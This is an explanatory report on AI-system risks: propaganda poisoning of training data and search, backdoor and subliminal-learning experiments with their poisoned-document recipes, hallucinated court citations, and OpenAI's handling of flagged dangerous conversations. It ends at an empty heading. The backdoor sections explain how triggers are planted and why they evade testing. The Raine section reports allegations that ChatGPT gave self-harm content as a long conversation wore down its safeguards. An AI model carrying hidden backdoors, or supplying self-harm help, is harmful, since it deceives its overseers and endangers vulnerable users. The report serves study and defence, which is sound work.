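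NPR's and GDI's results differ partly because they chose different topics and partly because they counted answers differently. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it added a warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. The choice of topics matters because the risk to a user depends heavily on whether reliable sources have covered the question.

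### Learned in training or found by search

A chatbot may repeat a false claim because it learned the claim in training or just found it on the web. Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation* points out that poisoning live search works immediately and leaves the model unchanged. This resembles EchoLeak, in which Copilot read hostile text while working, except that the text contains false claims instead of instructions. Miller counts more than 50 companies that sell generative engine optimisation, which means getting content into AI answers. Researchers at the think tank Demos warn that Russia could use this industry, according to Euronews (2026).

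An operator can remove a website from a chatbot's search right away, but a claim the model learned in training stays in its weights until the developer retrains it.

Most of the audits don't separate falsehoods learned in training from those found through search, but the newest results probably come mainly from search. The stories in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and many were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate at which chatbots repeated falsehoods in NewsGuard's tests had doubled in a year, during which chatbots gained web access and declined fewer questions. An auditor could better separate the two sources by asking each question again with search turned off.

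DFRLab found separate evidence that propaganda reaches training data. Pravda articles were in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and DFRLab also found signs that models had absorbed some of the articles.

State media offer a larger and better-studied example. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced Chinese state-coordinated news from training data to the answers of commercial models. They found more than 3.1 million documents whose phrasing overlapped substantially with that news, about 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of one large training set, according to UC San Diego. They also found that models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. State media enter models by the same route as poisoned data, though this isn't poisoning in the strict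 sense, since governments controlled newspapers long before language models existed. State media's share of the text can be much higher in languages with less text online, reaching up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

### The 250-document experiment

One kind of poisoning requires far fewer documents than the Pravda network has published. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities showed this for backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

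Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so the attack would become harder as models grew. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each of these documents contained:

1. Up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text.
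2. The trigger phrase.
3. Between 400 and 900 tokens of random gibberish.

The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever it met the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the next token is, on average, as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

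With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest model's training data, as in one earlier experiment, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

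The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly weakened the backdoor.

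It is less clear how well the attack would work on a commercial model. The largest model in the experiment was a fifth the size of the largest LLaMA model of 2023. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. More complicated behaviour, such as sabotage by an agent, might need more examples.

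The researchers also put the documents directly into the training set, whereas an outside attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. If the filters removed 99% of them, the attacker would have to publish 25,000 documents to get 250 through. The Pravda network publishes that many articles in less than three days.

The 250-document experiment doesn't show that 250 articles could make a model repeat a false story about Ukraine. A trigger can be a phrase that appears nowhere else, so no other document pairs it with a different response. A false news story has to compete with accurate reports on the same subject. Consistent with this, research that NPR cites found that fact-checking articles in the training data can greatly improve a model's answers about such stories.

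### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A developer who read every training document would still miss some kinds of influence. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes also becomes fond of cats, although the training data never mentions them.

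Cloud and colleagues filtered the data to keep only numbers in the right format. In one version, they trained the teacher to behave badly and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave some harmful answers. The researchers also asked language models to look for signs of the trait in the data, and the models could not reliably find any.

The effect generally requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model, and a short calculation suggests why. Let $\theta$ be the starting weights they share, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that gives it the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step towards the teacher's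 outputs changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a positive step size, and

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the two models start from different weights, the difference in their outputs is no longer $J\Delta$ and the argument fails. A company that distils a competitor's model is therefore unlikely to pick up hidden traits this way, because the two models start from different weights. The risk is greater for a developer that trains a new version of its own model on text from an older one.

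In later work, Schrodi and others reproduced the effect in Gemma 3, a small open Google model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributed it to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a large table of weights $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two much smaller tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA might typically train about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If LoRA is the cause, developers could avoid the problem by training all the weights, though this would cost more. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check whether LoRA explains the results for the GPT models, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

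### Before training and in use

A classifier could detect signs of data poisoning at three points: when the developer collects the poisoned document, when a user's message triggers the behaviour, and when the model replies.

| What the poisoner plants | Training document | User's message | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a false news story | A news article | A question about the news | A plausible sentence that is false |
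| Gibberish after a trigger | Text that turns into gibberish | Ordinary text with the trigger | Gibberish |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | A harmful question with an answer | A harmful question with the trigger | A harmful answer |
| A trait passed on through numbers | A list of numbers | Any question that brings out the trait | Often acceptable on its own |

The documents in the first and last rows look harmless under the same-message test. A neutral model could have written the same list of numbers, and "Russian forces have taken the village" is true of some villages and false of others. A filter could remove the documents in the middle rows, because gibberish and harmful answers are recognisable, but a more careful attacker can avoid such obvious examples. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others, who taught a model a response to specific prompts without including either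 the prompts or the response in its training data.

An attacker can choose any phrase as the trigger, so a message that contains it can look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know it. Testers are also unlikely to find it by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a million test prompts with one phrase each would cover less than one in a hundred million of them. Trying a similar phrase doesn't help, because the poisoned models in the experiment behaved normally when the researchers did so.

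A message-level classifier is most useful when it checks the model's replies, because it can detect gibberish or instructions for a weapon without any information about the trigger. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the fine-tuned model's answers into refusals and compliance, and an operator could run a similar check on live replies. The classifier would miss a false report about Volnoye, because detecting it would require information about what had happened there.

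### Controls on the data and the finished model

A developer that records where each document came from can exclude a source without judging every text. The team behind TildeOpen, an open language model, removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the model's training data. The team also filtered Russian-language text by topic. It knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out state propaganda this way.

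Lists of sites go out of date quickly. Techdirt quotes NewsGuard's warning that the network keeps adding domains and mostly republishes claims from elsewhere, so the same false claim can appear on a site that is not on any list. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's web search, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. Claude still agreed with the false claims about as often as before, although 34 answers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

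A developer that excluded all state media could also lose more than a sixth of its web text in Uyghur. It could instead keep the articles and label them, or add reliable reporting in the same language, though there may be little of it.

Recording where training data came from is also the best available protection against traits hidden in numbers. The numbers look harmless, but the record can show which model generated them and whether that model shares a base with the one being trained. For examples bought from contractors, the developer can record who wrote each one, check a sample, and remove everything from a supplier found to be dishonest. Limiting each supplier to 1% of the data would do little, because 1% of the largest training set in the 250-document experiment is about 1.5 million documents, far more than the 250 poisoned documents used.

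After training, the developer can put the same questions to the new model and the previous version. If the old model named cats as its favourite animal in 10% of answers and the new one does so in 60%, something in the training caused the change, even though each reply is acceptable on its own. As with pooling accounts, the pattern appears only across many messages. The developer still has to ask about the right trait, and training on clean data also changes many answers.

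An audit before release can find poisoning that doesn't need a trigger, if it covers the right topics and languages. Auditors should also ask each question several times. If a model presents a false claim as fact in a quarter of its answers, asking once misses the problem 75% of the time, while asking eight times independently misses it about 10% of the time. For poisoning that does need a trigger, Souly and colleagues recommend more research on drawing out hidden behaviour and on filtering data before training.

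### Tampered packages and tampered models

Most companies don't train their own models, so they depend on a supplier to have done all this. This dependence is part of what OWASP calls supply chain risk.

The unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline was a supply-chain attack. The attacker had a valid credential, so users who checked the publisher's identity would not have noticed the fraud. A classifier on users' prompts and replies would not have helped either, because installing the release did the damage.

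Comparing the release with the previous version would have exposed the added installation step. A company that installed updates only after they were a day old would never have received this one, but urgent security fixes would also reach it a day late unless someone approved an exception.

A tampered model is harder to examine than a tampered software package. If a file's hash matches the one the developer published, the buyer knows that nobody altered the file after publication, but not whether the developer trained the model on poisoned data. Comparing the new weights with the old ones doesn't help much, because a legitimate update may change billions of numbers and nobody can tell from them what the model will do after a trigger.

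The buyer can ask the developer for training data records and audit results, and can run its own tests on the tasks it cares about. Narrow permissions also limit the damage a backdoored agent can do when someone sends the trigger.

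## Invented court citations and reliance on wrong answers

Language models also give wrong answers when nobody has tampered with them. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, which makes it a fault in the output. Overreliance, the OWASP entry that misinformation replaced, means trusting an output more than its reliability warrants. It is a fault in how someone uses the output, so it can occur even when the output is right. A lawyer who files an AI-written brief without reading it has relied on it too much, even if every case it cites exists.

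Some of the best evidence on both faults comes from courts, because judges publish what went wrong and often how it happened.

### From one brief to 2,334 cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the answer that it was. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had made misleading statements to the court.

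Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of such cases since April 2025. It had 2,334 entries by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin includes decisions in which AI produced invented material, usually fake citations, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to count every fake citation, so the database leaves out those that nobody noticed.

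Most of the entries come from the United States. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported in June that the database had 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 American, 173 Canadian, 74 Australian and 59 British cases. American court records are easier to search, which inflates the US share. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 British cases by October, though it also includes suspected ones.

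People who represent themselves account for more of the US cases than lawyers do. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October, of which 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

The number of cases per quarter worldwide has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, although he may still find more decisions from those weeks. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't consider the number of cases very large. The count may also have fallen because the remaining errors are harder to notice. According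 to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law.

A sanction from November 2026 involved both kinds of error. The European Court of Human Rights' *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026) describes a lawyer who used AI to draft her observations. She cited judgments that did not exist, nonexistent paragraphs of real judgments, and real judgments that plainly contradicted her argument. She called these "inaccuracies" and admitted she had not checked all the case law sufficiently. The judges considered this an understatement, because she had not checked some references at all and a quick search of the court's public database would have exposed many of the errors. The court had to spend considerable time verifying her work,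 and its president barred her from representing anyone there for two years.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The same thing happens in paid research. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a computer system that penalises jobseekers. The report cost about A$440,000. It cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

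Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October that disclosed the use of a tool based on GPT-4o. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed. They may well have been sound, but readers could not have used the first version's references to check them.

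### Why the text looks right

A legal citation usually gives the names of the parties, a volume and page number, the court and the year. Charlotin told AFP that a model can easily fill this fixed format with invented details, and that the only way to know whether a case exists is to check.

An invented citation can use the volume and page number of a real decision. Castel noted in his *Mata* opinion that the citation for one fake case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, matched an unrelated decision in this way. A message-level classifier could recognise an impossible date or a court that never existed, but the *Varghese* citation contained neither error.

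A guard model learns some law in training and might detect that a famous case is misquoted. But that check relies on the guard's own recall, which has the same weakness as that of the model it is checking. Most court decisions are obscure, so a guard that flagged every case it didn't recognise would flag many real ones.

The trajectory would help more because it shows whether an AI assistant opened a legal database during a run. If it didn't, its citations came from the model's memory or from the user, and somebody should check them. Lawyers don't always know whether their tool has used a database. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a case in which eight court filings by outside counsel for the insurer State Farm cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who had used the AI wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal research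 service, and that it checked citations itself.

### How a grounding check works

A grounding check compares an output with a source outside the model. For a legal brief, a full check has these steps:

1. A program finds each citation in the text.
2. It looks up the citation in a database of real decisions and flags any it can't find.
3. It compares the names of the parties, which would have exposed *Varghese*.
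4. It searches the decision for any words that the brief puts in quotation marks.
5. A person or a language model reads the decision to see whether it supports the brief's claim.

Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free tool that matches court citations against the more than 18 million in its collection (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Like a classifier, the tool can work at the message boundary, but it has a collection of citations to check against, which a classifier lacks.

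The lookup finds only some kinds of error:

| Error | What finds it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Looking up the citation |
| An invented quotation from a real case | Searching the text of the decision |
| A real case that doesn't support the claim | Reading the decision |
| A decision that a court has since overturned | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
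| An argument that harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

A failed lookup doesn't prove that a model invented the case, since no database is complete. Suppose a database lacks 2% of real decisions and a brief cites 30 cases, all of them real. If the gaps are independent, there is a 45% chance of at least one false flag. Each false flag takes someone a few minutes to check.

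Errors in the last three rows are harder to detect automatically. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey that found even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that courts have set aside or concede points their client didn't need to give up. A brief with these errors would pass a citation lookup because the cases it cites are real.

Many legal research tools retrieve documents before they answer, which should reduce invention. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and others that found error rates of 17 to 33% in such tools. The tools tested predate the current models, so the rates are probably lower now. But the problem has not disappeared. In April 2026 a lawyer in a US appeals court case, *United States v. Farris*, admitted to using CoCounsel, a tool made for lawyers. Vaquill found that, of the 117 US lawyers' entries that name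 a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which kind of tool is more reliable, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with each.

### When a wrong answer does harm

An invented citation can end the career of a lawyer who files it but hardly affects one who looks it up first. A simple model separates the reader's part from the model's. Let $q$ be the probability that an answer is wrong, $\hat q$ the reader's estimate of it, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of a check that would catch any error. A reader who weighs cost against risk skips the check when $\hat q L < c$. This is a mistake if

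$$\hat q L < c < qL.$$

Suppose 2% of a model's citations are wrong and looking one up costs \$10 of a lawyer's time. Vaquill found a median of \$3,000 among the US lawyers' entries with a dollar figure. If a wrong citation costs the lawyer that much, the expected loss from an unchecked citation is \$60, so the lawyer should check. A lawyer who believes that only one citation in a thousand is wrong would put the expected loss at \$3 and skip the check. A student who reads the same citation out of curiosity loses almost nothing if it is wrong, so they can reasonably skip the check.

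A message-level classifier might help estimate $q$, since some kinds of answer are wrong more often than others. The message doesn't contain the other quantities. The user may have mentioned a court deadline earlier in the conversation, which would suggest a high $L$, but people seldom tell a chatbot whether they intend to check its answer.

### Evidence about reliance itself

The most direct way to measure overreliance is to give people a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many wrong ones they accept. Another way is to look for the effects of reliance after people have used AI for some time, as researchers did in four Polish endoscopy centres.

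The centres had introduced an AI system that points out growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' adenoma detection rate without it, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 examinations without AI. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

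The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random. The patients may have differed, or detection may have been falling already. The doctors might also have chosen the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the other examinations. The review found no other direct evidence of this loss of skill.

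A smaller study suggests the opposite for beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally. Those trained with AI did better, but the study had only six doctors. Both results could be true, since a beginner may learn from the system's prompts while an expert gets out of the habit of searching.

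If the Polish doctors lost skill, the centres could have found out only by measuring the doctors' results. A monitor of the AI's outputs could not have detected the loss, because the decline appeared in examinations done without the AI.

Conversations with a chatbot contain more evidence about the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai with an automated tool meant to protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations that might give someone false beliefs, replace the person's own moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. These effects, which they call disempowerment, overlap with overreliance, but they don't count deference as harmful in itself, since following good advice can serve a person's aims.

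The most common severe form was potential for false beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages, appeared to send them unchanged, and came back for the next instruction, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. This dependence shows up over the whole conversation, since a single request for help with a message would look like ordinary editing.

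Even a whole conversation usually doesn't show what the user did next. Sharma, McCain and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for harm. They found some evidence of actual harm when users returned to report it, for example that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted because it didn't sound like them. Users who never mentioned the outcome left no such evidence, so the study can't measure how often actual harm occurred.

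Users' ratings don't fill this gap. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Someone who trusts a wrong answer may be satisfied with it until it fails. The share of rated conversations with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users, or in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

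### Duties to check and to disclose

American lawyers were already responsible for what they signed before ChatGPT existed. That duty didn't stop unchecked citations, as entries rose from four to 361 in a little under three years. The rise doesn't show whether lawyers became less careful, because their use of AI also grew.

Some lawyers cite invented cases again after a court has caught them. Scientific American reports that a lawyer sanctioned by Alabama's Supreme Court had promised not to cite a made-up precedent again, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer only deleted the quotation marks around invented quotations and kept the false statements of law.

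Harsher penalties might make people more careful, and the fall in cases during 2026 is consistent with that. But the models improved over the same months, and the way courts introduced penalties makes it impossible to separate the two effects. Professional discipline also doesn't apply to self-represented litigants, who are behind most of the US cases. Many of them use AI because they can't get a lawyer, so a free lookup tool may help them more than the threat of punishment.

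Disclosure rules are meant to tell the judge which filings need a closer look. In the US District Court for the District of New Mexico, Judge Margaret Strickland's *Standing Order Establishing Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires anyone who prepares a filing with generative AI to name the tool and certify that they have checked the document's accuracy. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for its whole region but decided against it.

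A disclosure is less informative when AI use is normal. Hicks reports that most legal professionals now use general AI tools at work, so honest disclosures would mark a large share of filings, most of them presumably fine. People also can't disclose AI use they don't know about. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes a Utah case in which an unlicensed law clerk had used ChatGPT, neither lawyer reviewed the petition before filing it, and their firm had no AI policy. The certificate of accuracy in Strickland's order is probably more useful than the disclosure, because it makes a particular person promise to check.

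### A second reader, and warnings on the screen

A second reader helps only if they check independently. Suppose an author misses 20% of fake citations and a reviewer would also miss 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 4% get through. If the reviewer skips the check because they assume the author has already done it, 20% still get through.

AFP describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. In Mississippi, a judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides of one case and warned about local counsel who act as a "rubberstamp" for colleagues elsewhere. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware lawyer who said he had received the filing at the last minute.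 A reviewer in that position needs the right to delay the filing in order to check it properly.

Scientific peer review has a similar weakness. Researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 2.47 million biomedical papers and found that the rate of made-up references had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Expert reviewers had approved these papers, but they usually judge the argument without looking up every reference.

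Interface warnings cost almost nothing, but users may stop noticing one that appears under every answer, much as developers get used to approving an agent's actions. Court decisions rarely record what was on a lawyer's screen, so they can't show how often a warning prevented a mistake. Marketing can also undermine warnings. According to Charlotin, a lawyer sanctioned in California pointed out that the maker of her research tool had advertised "hallucination-free" citations.

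Readers can act on a warning about a particular citation. UNC Law Library reports that the legal database Lexis has begun putting a notice on real court decisions that discuss fake cases, so that researchers don't mistake the fake cases for real ones. An AI assistant could similarly mark each citation it couldn't find in a database.

Courts and publishers could also run the lookup themselves when they receive a document. Topaz and colleagues recommend this for scientific papers. This check would protect the recipient even if the author had checked nothing, and would probably have caught the nonexistent judgments in the Romanian lawyer's filing. It would not have caught the real judgments that contradicted her argument, which someone would still have to read.

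People may check AI output more often if they expect somebody to notice when they don't. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 study in which service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A law firm could verify a random tenth of its filings in full. A lawyer who submitted 20 unchecked briefs a year would then have an 88% chance of having at least one examined.

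## Conversations OpenAI flagged, and what followed

A classifier's flag can prevent harm only if it leads to action. OpenAI's automated systems reportedly detected warning signs from two ChatGPT users months before people died. One was a Californian teenager who took his own life in April 2025. The other carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

Four things have to happen before a warning sign leads to help:

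1. Flag: a classifier scores a message as a sign of danger.
2. Pattern: a program or a person puts together the signs from several days or weeks.
3. Decision: a person judges how serious the danger is and what to do.
4. Action outside the chat: a parent, a friend or the police learns of the danger and responds.

A message-level classifier can only flag messages. Finding a pattern requires the whole conversation or the account's history, and the last two steps depend on people and the rules they follow.

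### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. The allegations about detection are in the *First Amended Complaint*, a revised version of the suit by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

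These figures are allegations. The complaint presents the scores as records from OpenAI's systems, and it names the Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If the lawyers ran the conversations through that service after Adam's death, the scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not that OpenAI received 377 alerts at the time.

If the counts are right, the pattern over time was much clearer than most of the individual scores. A rule based only on scores above 90% would have missed 94% of the flagged messages. A rule that compared each week with the same user's earlier weeks would have detected a roughly eightfold rise, but only if it counted flags rather than measuring their share of all messages. According to the complaint, Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, so flags may have stayed at around 1% of the total throughout.

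The last photograph he sent, shortly before his death, scored 0% for self-harm, according to the complaint. Months of earlier conversation would have made its meaning clear, but a classifier that scored the image alone had none of that context.

OpenAI acknowledged related weaknesses in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued. It says that ChatGPT's safety training can become less reliable over a long conversation, so ChatGPT may first suggest a helpline and much later give an answer it should have withheld. It also says that content sometimes got past OpenAI's blocks because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. The complaint cites OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts and 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The longer tests may have used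 harder questions, so length may not explain the whole difference.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. In its filing, the company said the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). It said that Adam had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product, because its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

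In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a California court had coordinated several mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the proceeding was still open in October, when lawyers expected four new suits to join it.

The Raines allege that OpenAI failed at every step after the flag. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI had tools to stop dangerous conversations or send them to human reviewers, but chose not to use them for self-harm. They learned what their son had written only when they searched his devices after his death. OpenAI's description of its safeguards that August partly fits this account. OpenAI said it sent conversations to human reviewers when users planned to harm others. When users were at risk of harming themselves, it relied on ChatGPT to suggest help, such as the 988 crisis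 line in the United States or Samaritans in the UK, and did not contact the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, after she had described gun violence over several days. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the company's rules. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder.

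On 10 February 2026 the attacker killed eight people, including five schoolchildren, and then herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral to the police. OpenAI has since made the criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. She wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria.

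By OpenAI's account, the same conversations would now lead to a different result, even with the same classifier. O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". If those criteria were in force before the shooting, applying them to accounts already banned for violence might have led OpenAI to report this one in time.

Who made the original decision is in dispute. Thirty people who were present at the shooting sued in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Lehane had no part in the decision and public relations played no role in it. If managers overruled the investigators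 to protect the company's image, lowering the threshold for referrals won't help much unless the investigators can make referrals themselves. If the staff applied the existing threshold, changing it may be enough.

OpenAI also failed to notice when the attacker opened another account after the ban and kept using ChatGPT. The company has a system to find banned users who return, but discovered this account only after the police released her name.

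It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News. New evidence of planning might have led them to do more, but outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence was because OpenAI has not published the conversations. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a magazine article about them that doesn't identify its sources.

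### A report that led to an arrest

In a Florida case, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026 and later described plans to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations, reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI, according to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* ("The first person arrested after an AI reported him", 2026).

IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) ("A Florida man described a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend to ChatGPT, and OpenAI reported it") reports that in May federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of the man's ChatGPT messages. An officer concluded that they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Police checked that the woman was safe. She had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him, which gave police evidence from outside ChatGPT. They arrested him that month, and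 in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

| Step | Raine (as alleged) | Tumbler Ridge | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 377 messages flagged, but the last image missed | Account flagged | Conversations flagged |
| Pattern | Nobody acted on the rising number of flags | Reviewers examined the account, but OpenAI missed the second one | Two months of messages showed the threats growing |
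| Decision | OpenAI did not use human review for self-harm | OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police | OpenAI reported the user |
| Action outside the chat | None | None before the attack | Police protected the woman and made an arrest |

The Florida case shows that a referral can give police something to act on when the user has named a victim who can confirm the danger, though nobody can know whether the man would have carried out his threats. The Tumbler Ridge decision was harder if, as OpenAI maintains, the conversations contained no imminent plan.

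### More than a million people a week

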